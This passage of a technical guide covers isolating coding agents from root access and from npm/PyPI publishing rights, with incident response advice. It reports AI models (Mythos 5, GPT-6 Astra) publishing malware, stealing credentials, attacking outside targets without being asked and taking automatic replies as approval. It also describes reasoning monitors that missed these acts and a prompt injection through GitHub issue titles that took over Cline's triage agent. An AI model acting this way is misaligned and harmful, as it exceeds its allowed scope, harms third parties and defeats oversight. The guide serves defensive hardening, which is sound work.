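bash -c 'compgen -e'
```

`id` prints the account's number and groups. The number should not be 0, which is root's, and the groups should not include `sudo`, `wheel`, `admin`, `docker` or `lxd`. `sudo -n -l` lists the commands the account may run with `sudo`, and `-n` makes it fail instead of waiting for a password. It should either fail or print that the user may not run `sudo`. `sudo -n true` is a weaker test because it can miss an entry that permits only one command. `docker ps` should fail too, unless the agent has its own copy of Docker. The last command lists the names of the environment variables without their values, so the developer can look for stray credentials without sending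 them to the model.

In Claude Code, the agent needs to run these commands for them to test the sandbox reliably. Anthropic warns that shell commands a user types after an exclamation mark usually run outside the sandbox. For Codex, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a `codex sandbox` command that runs any other command under the sandbox's restrictions.

A sandbox can also make the account look safer than it is. If `sudo` fails only because of the sandbox, it will work when a command runs outside the sandbox. Repeating the check once with the sandbox off shows whether the account itself can use `sudo`.

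### Accounts, containers, sandboxes and virtual machines compared

Separate accounts and rootless containers are two of several ways to keep an agent from having root on the host. Root in an ordinary Docker container has the same user number as root on the host, although Docker withholds some of its powers. A rootless container instead maps root to an ordinary user on the host, so an agent can install system packages inside the container but has only that user's rights if it escapes. A virtual machine isolates the agent more strongly because it runs its own kernel, the core of the operating system.

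| Choice | What it protects | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account | System files and the developer's private files | A second set of tools, logins and project files | The account belongs to a powerful group, or the developer runs the agent's scripts |
| Rootless container | System files and every folder that nobody shares with the container | An image to build and maintain | Someone shares the home directory or a Docker socket, or the kernel has a flaw |
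| Operating-system sandbox | Files outside the project, and usually the network | Some tools don't work inside it | A command runs outside it, or the sandbox doesn't start |
| Virtual machine | The host's files and its kernel | Memory, disk space and slower starts | Someone shares folders or copies credentials into it |
| Narrow sudoers entry | Little, unless the command is fixed | Careful writing and review | The permitted command can start another one |

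Anthropic considers a dedicated virtual machine the strongest separation and recommends it where a security policy requires a separate kernel. Containers share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw can let a program escape its container. Similarly, a `sudo` flaw like the one Qualys found in 2021 can let a program running under a separate account gain root access. Installing security updates promptly matters more for an account or a container than for a virtual machine, where an attacker who exploited such a flaw would still have to break out of the virtual machine to reach the host.

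For everyday work with a person watching, a separate account with the harness's sandbox turned on is a good balance. An agent that runs unattended should have its whole harness inside a container or virtual machine. Anthropic advises the same for Claude Code, because its built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. If the agent needs Docker, a virtual machine is the better choice, because a container with access to the host's Docker service no longer isolates the agent from the host. Docker Sandboxes gives each agent a small virtual machine with its own Docker service.

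The options also work well together. A sandbox inside a container limits individual commands, and the container limits everything else. In some containers, the sandbox won't start without a weaker setting. Anthropic recommends that setting only when the container already provides enough isolation.

### What the built-in sandboxes do about root

Codex's sandbox is on by default. According to OpenAI, commands inside it can normally write only to the workspace (the project folder and temporary directories) and have no network access. `sudo apt-get install` would therefore fail even if the account had root, because it couldn't download the package or write to the system folders. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that on Linux, Codex makes the entire file system read-only and then makes the workspace writable again.

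OpenAI's *Permissions* lists three current profiles, `:read-only`, `:workspace` and `:danger-full-access`. The last removes the sandbox, so `sudo` works whenever the account permits it. Some older guides recommend the `--full-auto` option for unattended runs. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, reports that OpenAI removed it from `codex exec`, the command for such runs, in an early release of version 0.152.0. Scripts that use the option need a replacement, and `:danger-full-access` is a poor one because `--full-auto` kept the sandbox on.

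Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on with `/sandbox` or in a settings file. If the sandbox can't start, such as when a required program is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. Claude may also retry a command outside the sandbox after it fails inside. The retry runs without approval in the mode that skips permission prompts, and in other modes if an allow rule matches the command. If the account still has passwordless `sudo`, a command that failed in the sandbox can then succeed as root.

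Anthropic documents settings that close these gaps:

```
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

The second setting makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start, and the third turns off the retry. Commands listed in `excludedCommands` always run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. People often list `docker` there because Docker doesn't work in the sandbox, but this can restore the access they were trying to remove. Hooks and local MCP servers (programs that give the model extra tools) also run outside the sandbox, but an account without `sudo` still limits them.

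On Linux, both harnesses build their sandboxes with bubblewrap. It sets a kernel flag, `no_new_privs`, that prevents a program from gaining rights when it starts another one. Sudo depends on gaining rights this way, so it can't become root inside the sandbox, whatever the sudoers file permits. On macOS, both use Apple's Seatbelt framework, which works differently, so it's worth running the `sudo` check there too.

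Setting up bubblewrap can require root because Ubuntu 24.04 and later restrict a kernel feature it needs. OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives a command that lifts the restriction for every program on the machine, while Anthropic's instructions lift it for bubblewrap alone. The narrower change is better because the restriction exists to make kernel flaws harder to exploit. A person should make either change before the agent's first session.

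### Example: a missing system library

Suppose an agent is working on a Python project that uses psycopg2, a package for connecting to PostgreSQL databases. The agent runs `pip install psycopg2`, which tries to compile the package and stops with the message "pg_config executable not found". On Debian and Ubuntu, `pg_config` comes with the system package `libpq-dev`. The usual advice online is to run `sudo apt-get install libpq-dev`, and an agent with passwordless `sudo` will probably do so.

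Without `sudo`, the agent needs to know what to do when a command requires root. Jha and colleagues found that errors made runs two to three times longer, and the longer runs were more likely to include harmful behaviour. A line in the project's instruction file can tell the agent when to stop: "You have no root access. If a system package is missing, name it and stop." Nothing enforces this line, and the paper didn't test such instructions, but the worst result of ignoring it is now a failed command.

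The person who receives the agent's report should first check whether the project needs the system library. The `psycopg2-binary` package includes a compiled copy of the library and installs without root. It is suitable for development and testing, although its maintainers recommend compiling `psycopg2` for production. If the tests only need a working database connection, replacing `psycopg2` with `psycopg2-binary` in the requirements file solves the problem.

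If the project has to compile psycopg2, the library can go into the image. A minimal Dockerfile, the recipe from which Docker builds an image, looks like this:

```
FROM python:3.13-slim
RUN apt-get update && apt-get install -y build-essential libpq-dev
RUN useradd --create-home agent
USER agent
WORKDIR /home/agent
```

The two `RUN` lines execute as root while a person builds the image. They install a compiler and the library, then create an ordinary account. The `USER` line makes every container from this image start under that account, and the base image doesn't contain `sudo`. A real version would also install the harness. The person then starts a container with the project folder attached, but not the home directory or the Docker socket, and makes sure the new account can write to the folder. Inside the container, the agent creates a virtual environment and runs `pip install psycopg2`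 again, which now succeeds without root.

Codex's cloud service separates setup from the agent's work. According to OpenAI, a setup phase with network access installs the dependencies, and the agent then works offline by default. Before the agent starts, the service also removes any secrets that the setup needed.

If the project later needs another library, someone adds its name to the `apt-get` line and rebuilds. The agent can propose the edit, but a person should read it before building. They should look closely at misspelled or unfamiliar package names and at any change to the `USER` line, because deleting that line would make the next container start as root.

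Without a container, the agent can run under a separate account and wait while the person installs `libpq-dev` from their own. On a shared server where nobody will install it, the library is often available through conda, a package manager that works in the home directory.

Each missing package interrupts the work and requires a few minutes of rebuilding. Most projects rarely change their system libraries, so these interruptions soon almost stop. They can be too frequent for someone who is trying out unfamiliar software and needs a new library every few minutes. In that case, it makes more sense to let the agent run as root inside a disposable virtual machine with no credentials, and to copy the list of packages into a Dockerfile afterwards.

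## What follows an unwanted release

Removing `sudo` doesn't stop an agent from publishing, so a developer may still have to deal with an unwanted release. The companies involved in two such cases in 2026 published detailed accounts, including how long the clean-up took.

### A malicious package on PyPI

Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, made the first release during a capture-the-flag exercise, a test of hacking ability in which the model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access. This was false, because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had misunderstood each other about the setup.

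According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), the model uploaded a malicious package to the real PyPI, where it stayed for about an hour. The package ran on 15 systems. One was a security company's scanner, which installs Python packages to check them for malware. The package sent some of the company's credentials to the model, which used them to get into more of the company's systems.

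Early in the run, the model reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that the internet it had reached was simulated, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026. When scanners began to install the package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

In July, Anthropic considered the incident closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as people intend. The prompt contained a false statement, which the model seemed to have believed. But Anthropic said the model went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed.

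Anthropic revised that diagnosis in a longer assessment later in the year, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed based only on what the model said. It now attributes the incident to the model's biased reasoning, which favoured whatever justified carrying on, and to its recklessness in pursuing the task.

Some details of the account also changed. The model published three versions of the package, and PyPI removed the package within an hour. Anthropic now thinks that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that were deliberately scanning new packages. The session timed out while the model was preparing another malicious package.

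The new diagnosis is based partly on experiments with the record of the run. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's commands, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems, while the model had clearly labelled about 1% that way during the incident.

Anthropic also replayed the moment just before the model committed to the upload, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The signs raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without them. Adding a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet stopped the upload by that route every time, although in 22% of replays the model then looked for a simulated way to do it.

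These replays began partway through the run, so some of the behaviour may come from the model continuing what it was already doing. They are still strong evidence against July's explanation, because if a mistaken belief had been the main cause, weakening it should have changed what the model did.

### What carries over to ordinary coding

The incident doesn't indicate how often a coding agent would publish malware. The task called for a cyberattack from the start, and the model had its normal safety training but ran without the safeguards that block attacks in released products. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has asked for a cyberattack. It also tested its safeguards on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked all three, and those in Claude Code's auto mode would have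 blocked two.

Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from its own tests and training, and found four incidents in total, all in cybersecurity exercises from the same partner. This is some reassurance, but it doesn't give an incident rate for coding agents, because the first stage of the search found signs of internet access in only 9.2 million of them.

Mythos 5 spent most of its 1,881 actions trying to get an account that would let it upload. Other agents work around obstacles too. The ones Jha and colleagues tested did so in milder ways after errors as ordinary as an unreadable file, though nobody had asked them to attack anything.

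In Anthropic's tests, when a reminder of which systems were in scope was inserted just before a harmful action, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays. With three of the model's own turns between the reminder and the action, it stopped in only 40%. The exact figures may not hold for everyday work, because they come from an attack. But the drop is relevant to written instructions, since a line such as "never publish" at the top of a project's instruction file may come hundreds of steps before the command it is meant to prevent.

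A second model that checks the agent's reasoning can also fail. Anthropic tried new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, but they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. This is a good reason to judge a publish command by where it would send the package, whatever the agent says about it.

A developer might make a false statement like the one in the prompt during everyday work, telling an agent that it is in a test environment and can publish freely when the project's configuration still points to the public registry. The agent would have no reason to hesitate, and the registry would accept the package.

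Mythos 5 started without a publish token and opened its own PyPI account. Withholding the developer's token protects the developer's own packages, but it can't stop an agent with open internet access from publishing under another name. Preventing that requires restricting the agent's network access.

### The Cline release

The second case involves Cline, an open-source coding agent that runs in code editors and has a separate terminal version, Cline CLI. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline CLI. Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, reports that the Cline team compared the package with the previous release and found that only its manifest had changed, with a new version number and an install script that added another program, OpenClaw, to the user's machine.

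OpenClaw is a legitimate AI agent that people run on their own computers, but Cline's users had not asked for it. According to The Hacker News, the security company StepSecurity reported roughly 4,000 downloads over about eight hours. Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. A researcher at Endor Labs, another security company, rated the overall impact low, partly because the script didn't start OpenClaw's background service.

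Cline's count of 4,000 downloads probably overstates the number of people affected. If Anthropic is right that only scanners ran the PyPI package, some of Cline's downloads were probably automatic too. The low impact was also luck, since whoever held the token could have put any command in the install script.

### Did an issue-triage agent leak the token?

In December 2025, Cline set up Claude to read and respond to each new issue on its GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the agent could run shell commands. The agent's job had no permission to change Cline's code, but it shared a cache (files that automated jobs reuse to save time) with the nightly job that published test versions and held the publishing tokens.

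*Clinejection* (2026), by the security researcher Adnan Khan, explains how instructions hidden in an issue's title could take over Cline's triage agent. The attacker could then use the shared cache to reach the nightly release job and its tokens. Khan tried the first step on his own copy of the project, and the agent ran the planted command in every attempt. The token for nightly versions could also publish ordinary releases, because npm ties such tokens to a package and Cline used the same package for both.

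Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January and sent several more messages, but Cline fixed it only after he published his findings on 9 February. By then he had also found failures in the nightly jobs from 31 January to 3 February that suggested someone had tampered with the cache. On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed him claiming to hold npm credentials for Cline that still worked. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied on 11 February that it had revoked every old token, but on 17 February someone used one of them to publish version 2.3.0.

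The triage agent is the most likely source of the leak, but nobody has proved it. Khan wrote that it was unclear whether the tampering began with the triage job, though he called that the most obvious path. The Hacker News treats the link as established but also reports that it was unclear who was behind the release. Rizwan describes the flaw and then the use of the token, but does not identify the issue through which the token leaked.

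Even if Khan's explanation is right, the agent didn't publish anything. Its part ended when the attacker gained a foothold in Cline's automated jobs, and an outsider made the release eight days after Cline removed the agent. The case is evidence of the danger of running an agent with shell access near the secrets used for publishing, but not that agents release packages on their own initiative.

### AISI's tests of unrequested attacks

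The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own accident in July 2026. It ran one cyber challenge 122 times with several models. AISI reports that in 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations online. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two with its cyber classifiers switched off.

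The worst of these actions targeted a project whose source code is public. An agent tried to get malicious code accepted there, using fake identities to press the maintainer for approval. The maintainer spotted the code and refused. A package uploaded directly to npm or PyPI doesn't go through this kind of review.

AISI then built simulations to measure how often models attempt such supply-chain attacks, which put malicious code into software that other people install. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), most scenarios began with a compaction message, a summary that replaces the earlier part of a session that has become too long for the model. A follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), used summaries that described failed attempts at the task. It found that models typically moved through five stages, from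 investigating an outside target to trying to deliver malicious code to it.

AISI announced the results for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, on 28 September. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an unrequested attack in 29.2% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while the older GPT-5.5 never completed one. Astra still occasionally completed an attack when AISI's instructions explicitly limited the test to a list of local systems.

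AISI designed these scenarios around earlier incidents and ran them with cyber safeguards off, so the percentages don't show how often a coding session would end this way. AISI also notes that the models may have behaved differently because they noticed signs of a simulation. The comparison between models is more useful, since a newer model completed such attacks more than four times as often as its predecessor. But newer models did better in Anthropic's simulation of its own incident, where Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for the older Mythos 5.

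GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Some people set up a similar automatic reply to keep an unattended coding agent working overnight. If the agent asks whether to publish, it can take that reply as approval.

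### Mistaken releases in ordinary work

The accident that most developers have reason to worry about is an agent misreading a request and running `npm publish` on unfinished code. None of these cases is an example of that, and the studies by Zhong and colleagues and by Jha and colleagues don't measure it.

Such mistakes would also be hard to count from public records, because an agent's release looks like the developer's own. Unless the developer explains what happened, an outsider sees only a bad version followed by a better one.

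### How to respond, and how long it took

The first step is to stop the agent if it is still running. Five more steps follow, and the table gives the time each took in the two cases. The times for Cline count from the unwanted release unless the table gives a date.

| Step | Malicious package on PyPI | Cline CLI 2.3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke the credential | No stolen token, because the model had opened its own account | About 8 hours, after a failed attempt on 9 February |
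| Withdraw or deprecate the version | Within an hour, by PyPI | 8 hours 4 minutes |
| Release a clean version | Not needed | 7 hours 57 minutes |
| Warn users | From 27 July, 3 days after Anthropic found the incident | Advisory the same day, full account after 7 days |
| Replace exposed secrets | The security company had not noticed the theft before Anthropic contacted it | Tokens for the editor extension on 9 February, npm token on 17 February |

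**Revoking the credential** comes before withdrawing the version, because anyone who still holds a working token can publish another one. On 9 February, Cline deleted the wrong token. Rizwan explains that the team then checked npm's token page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens, but the exposed one didn't appear there. Cline now tests the credential directly.

The owner can check that a suspect npm token has been revoked by running `npm whoami` with it before and after the revocation. The first run should print the account's name and the second should fail. The remaining steps require a login, so the owner should create a new one on a machine the agent can't use.

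**Withdraw or deprecate the version.** If the release meets npm's conditions for unpublishing, the owner can remove it. Otherwise, two commands limit the damage. Suppose an agent has published version 2.4.2 of the invented package `date-tools` by mistake:

```
npm dist-tag add date-tools@2.4.1 latest
npm deprecate date-tools@2.4.2 "Published by mistake. Use 2.4.1."
```

The first command moves the `latest` label back to the previous version, so people who install the package without naming a version get that one. The second adds a warning to the bad version. On PyPI, the owner can yank the release instead.

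PyPI was much faster than Cline because its own security systems removed the package automatically. Cline's bad release also appeared in the middle of the night in California, which may account for part of the eight hours. A publisher shouldn't count on automatic removal, because a scanner may detect malware but can't detect that a harmless, half-finished version was released by mistake.

**Publishing a clean version**, 2.4.3 in this example, normally moves `latest` forward again. A person should build it from a commit they have reviewed rather than from the agent's working folder, which may still contain whatever went wrong.

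According to GitLab's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a copy of Cline's security advisory, Cline released its clean version at 11:23 a.m. and deprecated the bad one at 11:30. In Rizwan's account, Cline had done both by 11:23. The order hardly matters when the steps are minutes apart, but if the clean version needs hours of work, the owner should deprecate the bad one first.

Users need a warning because a new version doesn't undo what an install script has already done. Cline's users had to update and then remove OpenClaw with a separate command. A useful warning names the bad version, explains how to check for it, describes what it did and gives the clean-up commands. Rizwan includes all of this and also lists the unaffected Cline products, so that their users know they can ignore the warning.

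Removing a package stops new installations, but people who have already installed it still need to be warned. In the PyPI case, the package was removed quickly, but the warning came late. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, and identified the release a day later. None of the affected organisations had detected anything themselves.

Users who ran a malicious install script should replace every password, key and token that the script could have read. Cline's users didn't have to, because the script only installed OpenClaw. In the PyPI case, the model used credentials stolen from a security company to reach a live database before its session ended. Removing the package couldn't have prevented that, because the credentials had already been stolen.

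The publisher also has secrets to replace. If a token leaked from a build server, any other secret on that server may have leaked with it. The publisher should close the leak before creating new secrets, or those may leak the same way. Cline followed this order, removing the triage job before it started replacing credentials. If a second person is available, they can replace secrets while the other steps are under way. The publisher shouldn't wait for a clean version before replacing an exposed key to a cloud account or a customer database.

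After these steps, the owner should check for other unauthorised releases. Cline downloaded every npm package it had published during the exposure period and compared the files with its source code. An earlier audit had covered releases up to 9 February and correctly found nothing wrong, but the stolen token still worked. Cline has since moved to trusted publishing, so it no longer stores an npm token that could be stolen.

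## How to keep publishing rights from the agent

A coding agent can trigger a release even without a stored npm token. It needs either a credential the registry accepts or a way to start a build that can get one, and an agent running under a developer's account often has both.

### Where publishing rights sit

`npm login` now saves a two-hour session token in `~/.npmrc`, according to GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025). An agent that runs during those two hours can use the session. Some developers also keep a longer-lived publish token in the same file, in the project's own `.npmrc`, or in an environment variable such as `NPM_TOKEN`.

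If a project releases from a build server, an agent may also be able to publish through that server. In GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service, a file called a workflow lists the commands to run and the events that start them. A repository can hold secrets for its workflows, including a publish token. GitHub never displays a saved secret again, but a workflow can use it, so anyone who can add a workflow to the repository can usually use the secret too. The agent can add one with the developer's GitHub login, which `git push` and GitHub's `gh` command both use.

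| Location | How to find it | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| npm's configuration files | `grep -l _authToken ~/.npmrc .npmrc` | Run `npm logout` for a session; revoke a token and delete its line |
| Environment variable | `bash -c 'compgen -e'`, looking for names such as `NPM_TOKEN` or `NODE_AUTH_TOKEN` | Revoke the token, delete the line that sets it and restart the session |
| Secret on the build server | `gh secret list`, from a maintainer's account | Switch the workflow to trusted publishing, then delete the secret and revoke the token |
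| Release workflow | Search `.github/workflows` for `publish` and `id-token: write` | Take away the agent's right to change or start the workflow |
| GitHub login | `gh auth status` and `ssh -T git@github.com` | Run `gh auth logout` and remove the developer's SSH keys from the agent's account |

Deleting a token from a file leaves the token valid, and a copy may survive in a backup or in the record of an earlier agent session, so the owner should also revoke it. `npm token list` shows an account's tokens but omits login sessions, so someone may still be logged in when the list is empty. Outside npm, Python tools often read PyPI tokens from `~/.pypirc`, and Rust's package manager keeps its token in `~/.cargo/credentials.toml`.

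A separate account for the agent has none of these credentials unless someone copies the developer's `.npmrc` or SSH keys into it. If the agent has to install private packages, npm recommends a read-only token for that purpose.

### Check that the agent can't publish

The developer should ask the agent to run these commands in its own session:

```
npm whoami --registry=https://registry.npmjs.org/
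git push origin HEAD:refs/tags/agent-check
```

`npm whoami` should fail with the error `ENEEDAUTH`. If the agent has a read-only token, the command prints an account name instead, and the owner has to check the token's permissions on npm's website. A dry run of `npm publish` can't replace this check because it can finish without any credential.

The second command tries to create a tag, a label that many projects use to start a release. GitHub should reject the push. The tag's name must not trigger any workflow, because the push will succeed if the protection is missing. This check is necessary because `npm whoami`, as npm warns, doesn't test trusted publishing, where the right to publish belongs to the workflow, not to anyone's login.

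Neither command stops an agent from opening its own npm account, as Mythos 5 did on PyPI. Blocking the registry's address would prevent that, but npm uses the same address for downloads and uploads, so the agent couldn't install packages either. A company can block the address and still let the agent install packages from an internal mirror that only serves downloads.

### Limited tokens and two-factor confirmation

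Granular access tokens are the only kind that npm still supports. npm's *About access tokens* explains that an owner can restrict a token to as many as 50 packages and to certain internet addresses, and can give it an expiry date. Tokens that can publish last 90 days at most. These limits help against theft because a thief on another network can't use a token restricted to the office's addresses. They do less to prevent an agent's mistakes, because the agent works from the permitted address and is most likely to accidentally publish the package it is working on.

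Two-factor authentication (2FA) addresses that problem better. It requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone or a touch on a security key. With 2FA on, `npm publish` prompts for this second proof whether the agent uses a login session or an ordinary granular token, so the agent can't complete the release alone.

The main exception is a token with the "Bypass 2FA" option, which is meant for automated builds. The option is off by default, but when on, it overrides the 2FA settings of both the account and the package. The owner can prevent this by selecting "Require two-factor authentication and disallow tokens" in the package's settings.

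Until July 2026, someone with a leaked bypass token could create more tokens or add a maintainer, according to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026). Those actions now require a person to complete a 2FA check. GitHub plans to end direct publishing with bypass tokens in January 2027, but until then an agent that finds one can still publish.

The protection 2FA gives also depends on where the second factor is kept. If the recovery codes are in a text file on the same account, the agent can read them. A security key that needs a touch is safer, although its owner can still confirm a prompt that the agent triggered. When someone confirms a change to trusted publishing, npm offers to skip further 2FA checks for five minutes to make it easier to configure many packages at once. An agent that shares the login could use those minutes to authorise its own workflow.

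### How trusted publishing works

Trusted publishing replaces the stored token with a check of where the release comes from. On GitHub it works like this:

1. A maintainer registers a workflow on npm by giving the GitHub organisation or user, the repository and the workflow's file name. An environment, which is a named set of GitHub rules for a job, is optional.
2. An event such as a new version tag starts the workflow on GitHub's servers.
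3. GitHub gives the job a signed identity token stating which repository, workflow and branch or tag it is running from. The job needs the permission `id-token: write` to request one.
4. The npm program sends the identity token to the registry, which checks the signature and compares the token with the registered values.
5. If they match, the registry issues a credential that works for one package and expires within minutes, and the job uses it to upload the release.

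Optimism, a blockchain project that moved its releases to this method on another build service, CircleCI, notes that the credential is never stored. A coding agent on a developer's laptop therefore has no stored credential to find. With this method, npm also automatically adds provenance, a signed public record of a release's source repository and commit, to public packages built from public repositories on GitHub or GitLab.

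After a maintainer turns on trusted publishing, the registry still accepts tokens until the owner disallows them. A package can also have up to ten trusted publishers, and GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) states that a release needs to match only one of them. If a maintainer adds a strict configuration and forgets to delete a loose one, the loose one still works.

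### When push access becomes publish access

Trusted publishing protects the npm credential but makes the GitHub login more valuable to an attacker. On 9 September 2026, someone used a maintainer's GitHub account to release a malicious version of the npm package `@dforge-core/dforge-mcp`. The security company CloudSEK named the malware GHAPPIER. According to Infosecurity Magazine, CloudSEK found no flaw in GitHub or npm and no exploited package. The attacker already had push access to the project's main branch, possibly gained through an infected developer machine.

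The attacker changed three lines so that any push to the main branch started the release workflow, and 14 minutes later changed the workflow again so that it could publish unattended. The first malicious release failed. The second was the package's latest version for nearly 36 minutes, and it carried valid provenance because the project's own workflow had built it. According to CloudSEK, provenance confirms where an artefact was built but not whether its source can be trusted.

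A coding agent with the developer's GitHub login can make the same two changes without any malware. If asked to fix a release workflow that keeps failing, it might remove the condition that was blocking the release and push the change, which would publish the package without the agent running `npm publish`.

Protecting the main branch isn't enough to keep publishing rights from the agent. In June 2026 an attacker published more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages from temporary branches that existed for about a minute or less. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) explains that npm checks the workflow's file name but not its branch or contents, so a new file with the right name on a new branch passed without any change to the protected main branch. BoostSecurity inferred this from the releases because it couldn't see Red Hat's settings on npm, but npm's list of registered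 fields doesn't include a branch.

A push should get the same severity rating as the job it starts, so a push that can start a publishing job rates high on any branch, just like `npm publish`. Creating a release tag should also rate high. By default, anyone with write access to a GitHub repository can create tags, according to Evil Martians, a software consultancy with more than 100 open-source projects.

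Three GitHub settings can bring the rating down again:

- **An environment with branch or tag rules.** The maintainer names the environment in the npm configuration, and GitHub lets only certain branches or tags use it. A workflow on a temporary branch then can't get an identity token that npm accepts.
- **A tag ruleset.** Only the people on its list can create release tags.
- **A GitHub token without permission to change workflows.** GitHub rejects any push made with such a token if it alters a workflow file. A developer's ordinary SSH key doesn't have this limit.

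The last setting leaves a gap because a workflow usually runs scripts from elsewhere in the project, which the agent can edit. Evil Martians also warns that any dependency or third-party tool in a job with `id-token: write` can publish the package. Evil Martians recommends building in one job and publishing in another that installs nothing and uses no cache.

### Packages tied to a reusable name

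Bloom Security, another security company, found a different weakness in trusted publishing, made public in October 2026. npm identified each registered repository by its owner and name, such as `example-org/date-tools`. If the maintainer later renamed, transferred or deleted the repository, the old name could become available to anyone. A stranger who took it could publish the package without stealing a credential. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* reports that the exposed packages together had more than a million downloads a month.

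GitHub gives every repository a permanent number and already included it in the identity token, but npm didn't check the number. GitHub (2026) had recognised the general problem by April, when it announced that it would add permanent numbers to the names that cloud providers such as Amazon use to recognise workflows. Bloom reported the npm flaw in June.

GitHub announced its fix on 2 October. A new trusted publisher now expires unless it completes a successful release within 48 hours, and npm says this first release ties the configuration to the repository's "immutable identity". A stranger who later takes over the name should fail the check.

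It is unclear whether GitHub applied this to configurations that had published before the change. Nobody knows whether anyone exploited the flaw, and Bloom says npm's arrangement with GitLab has the same weakness. Maintainers should therefore run `npm trust list` and confirm that every repository listed still belongs to them. If a repository has moved, they should delete its entry and create a new one.

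For an ordinary coding agent, this flaw matters less than push access, because the agent would have to take over an abandoned name to exploit it. But agents often propose tidying up, and they may reasonably suggest renaming a repository. Whoever accepts the change should update the trusted publisher at the same time.

### Making a release wait for a person

A GitHub environment can also keep a job from starting until a named reviewer approves it, so the job can't request an identity token before then. This works for any registry that GitHub Actions can publish to, and it stops a release that an agent starts by accident.

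A program can submit the approval on GitHub, so an agent that uses a reviewer's GitHub login can approve its own release. The reviewer's login has to be out of the agent's reach. The npm configuration also has to name the GitHub environment that requires approval, or a workflow that leaves out the environment can publish without approval.

Staged publishing, generally available since May 2026, puts the approval on npm instead. `npm stage publish` uploads a version to a queue, and nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with 2FA. An automated job can upload without 2FA, but its short-lived credential can't approve anything. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) recommends approving from a trusted device and limiting the trusted publisher to staging, which makes the registry reject `npm publish` from that workflow. New configurations have had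 this limit by default since September, but those from before 20 May still allow direct publishing.

Staged publishing answers an objection to trusted publishing. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, once advised against trusted publishing for high-value packages, partly because it didn't fully enforce 2FA. Evil Martians similarly worried that someone could hack the build server and publish while the maintainers slept, but it now recommends staged publishing because a person with a security key makes the final decision. BoostSecurity believes that staging would have stopped the automated Red Hat releases. It would probably have stopped GHAPPIER too, since the attacker had the GitHub account but apparently not the maintainer's second factor.

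Build systems that can't use trusted publishing can use a stage-only token instead. This token can't release a new version, but it can deprecate existing versions and move labels such as `latest`. An agent with this token could make `latest` point to an old version with a known security flaw, and new users would install that version. npm says a stage-only token is not a general-purpose security boundary.

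Staging has effects that users may not expect. If an agent stages a package that doesn't exist yet, npm immediately publishes an empty placeholder under its name, which reveals the name of a confidential project. A staged version also reserves its number until someone rejects it. Maintainers can start approving releases out of habit, especially since npm is introducing batches in which one 2FA check approves up to 100 packages. A hacked build can add malicious code to a release they were expecting, so they need to inspect the package's contents before approving it.

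| Choice | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Token limited by package and lifetime | Releases of other packages, and use after it expires | Mistaken releases of the package the agent works on |
| 2FA at publication | Releases without a person | Bypass tokens, and a person who confirms without checking |
| Trusted publishing | Theft of a stored npm token | Anyone who can change or start the workflow |
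| Workflow that waits for a reviewer | Releases that start by accident | An agent with the reviewer's GitHub login |
| Staged publishing | Public release before approval with 2FA | Careless approval, and other credentials that can publish directly |

For most npm packages, the best arrangement is trusted publishing limited to staging, with tokens disallowed. This requires one deliberate action for each release, which is little work for a project that releases every few weeks but tiresome for one that publishes test versions every night. Such a project can use a separate package for its test versions, so that the workflow with direct publishing rights can't publish to the main package. Cline didn't separate its nightly and ordinary releases this way.

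### Example: a two-person project

Suppose Priya and Marek maintain `date-tools`, the invented package from earlier, in the GitHub repository `example-org/date-tools`. Their agent runs under a separate account on Priya's computer. They want it to prepare releases but not publish them.

Priya creates a fork, her own copy of the repository on GitHub, and gives the agent a deploy key for it. A deploy key is an SSH key that works for a single repository, so the agent can push to the fork but not to the project. If it runs the release workflow in the fork, npm rejects the upload because the identity token names the wrong repository.

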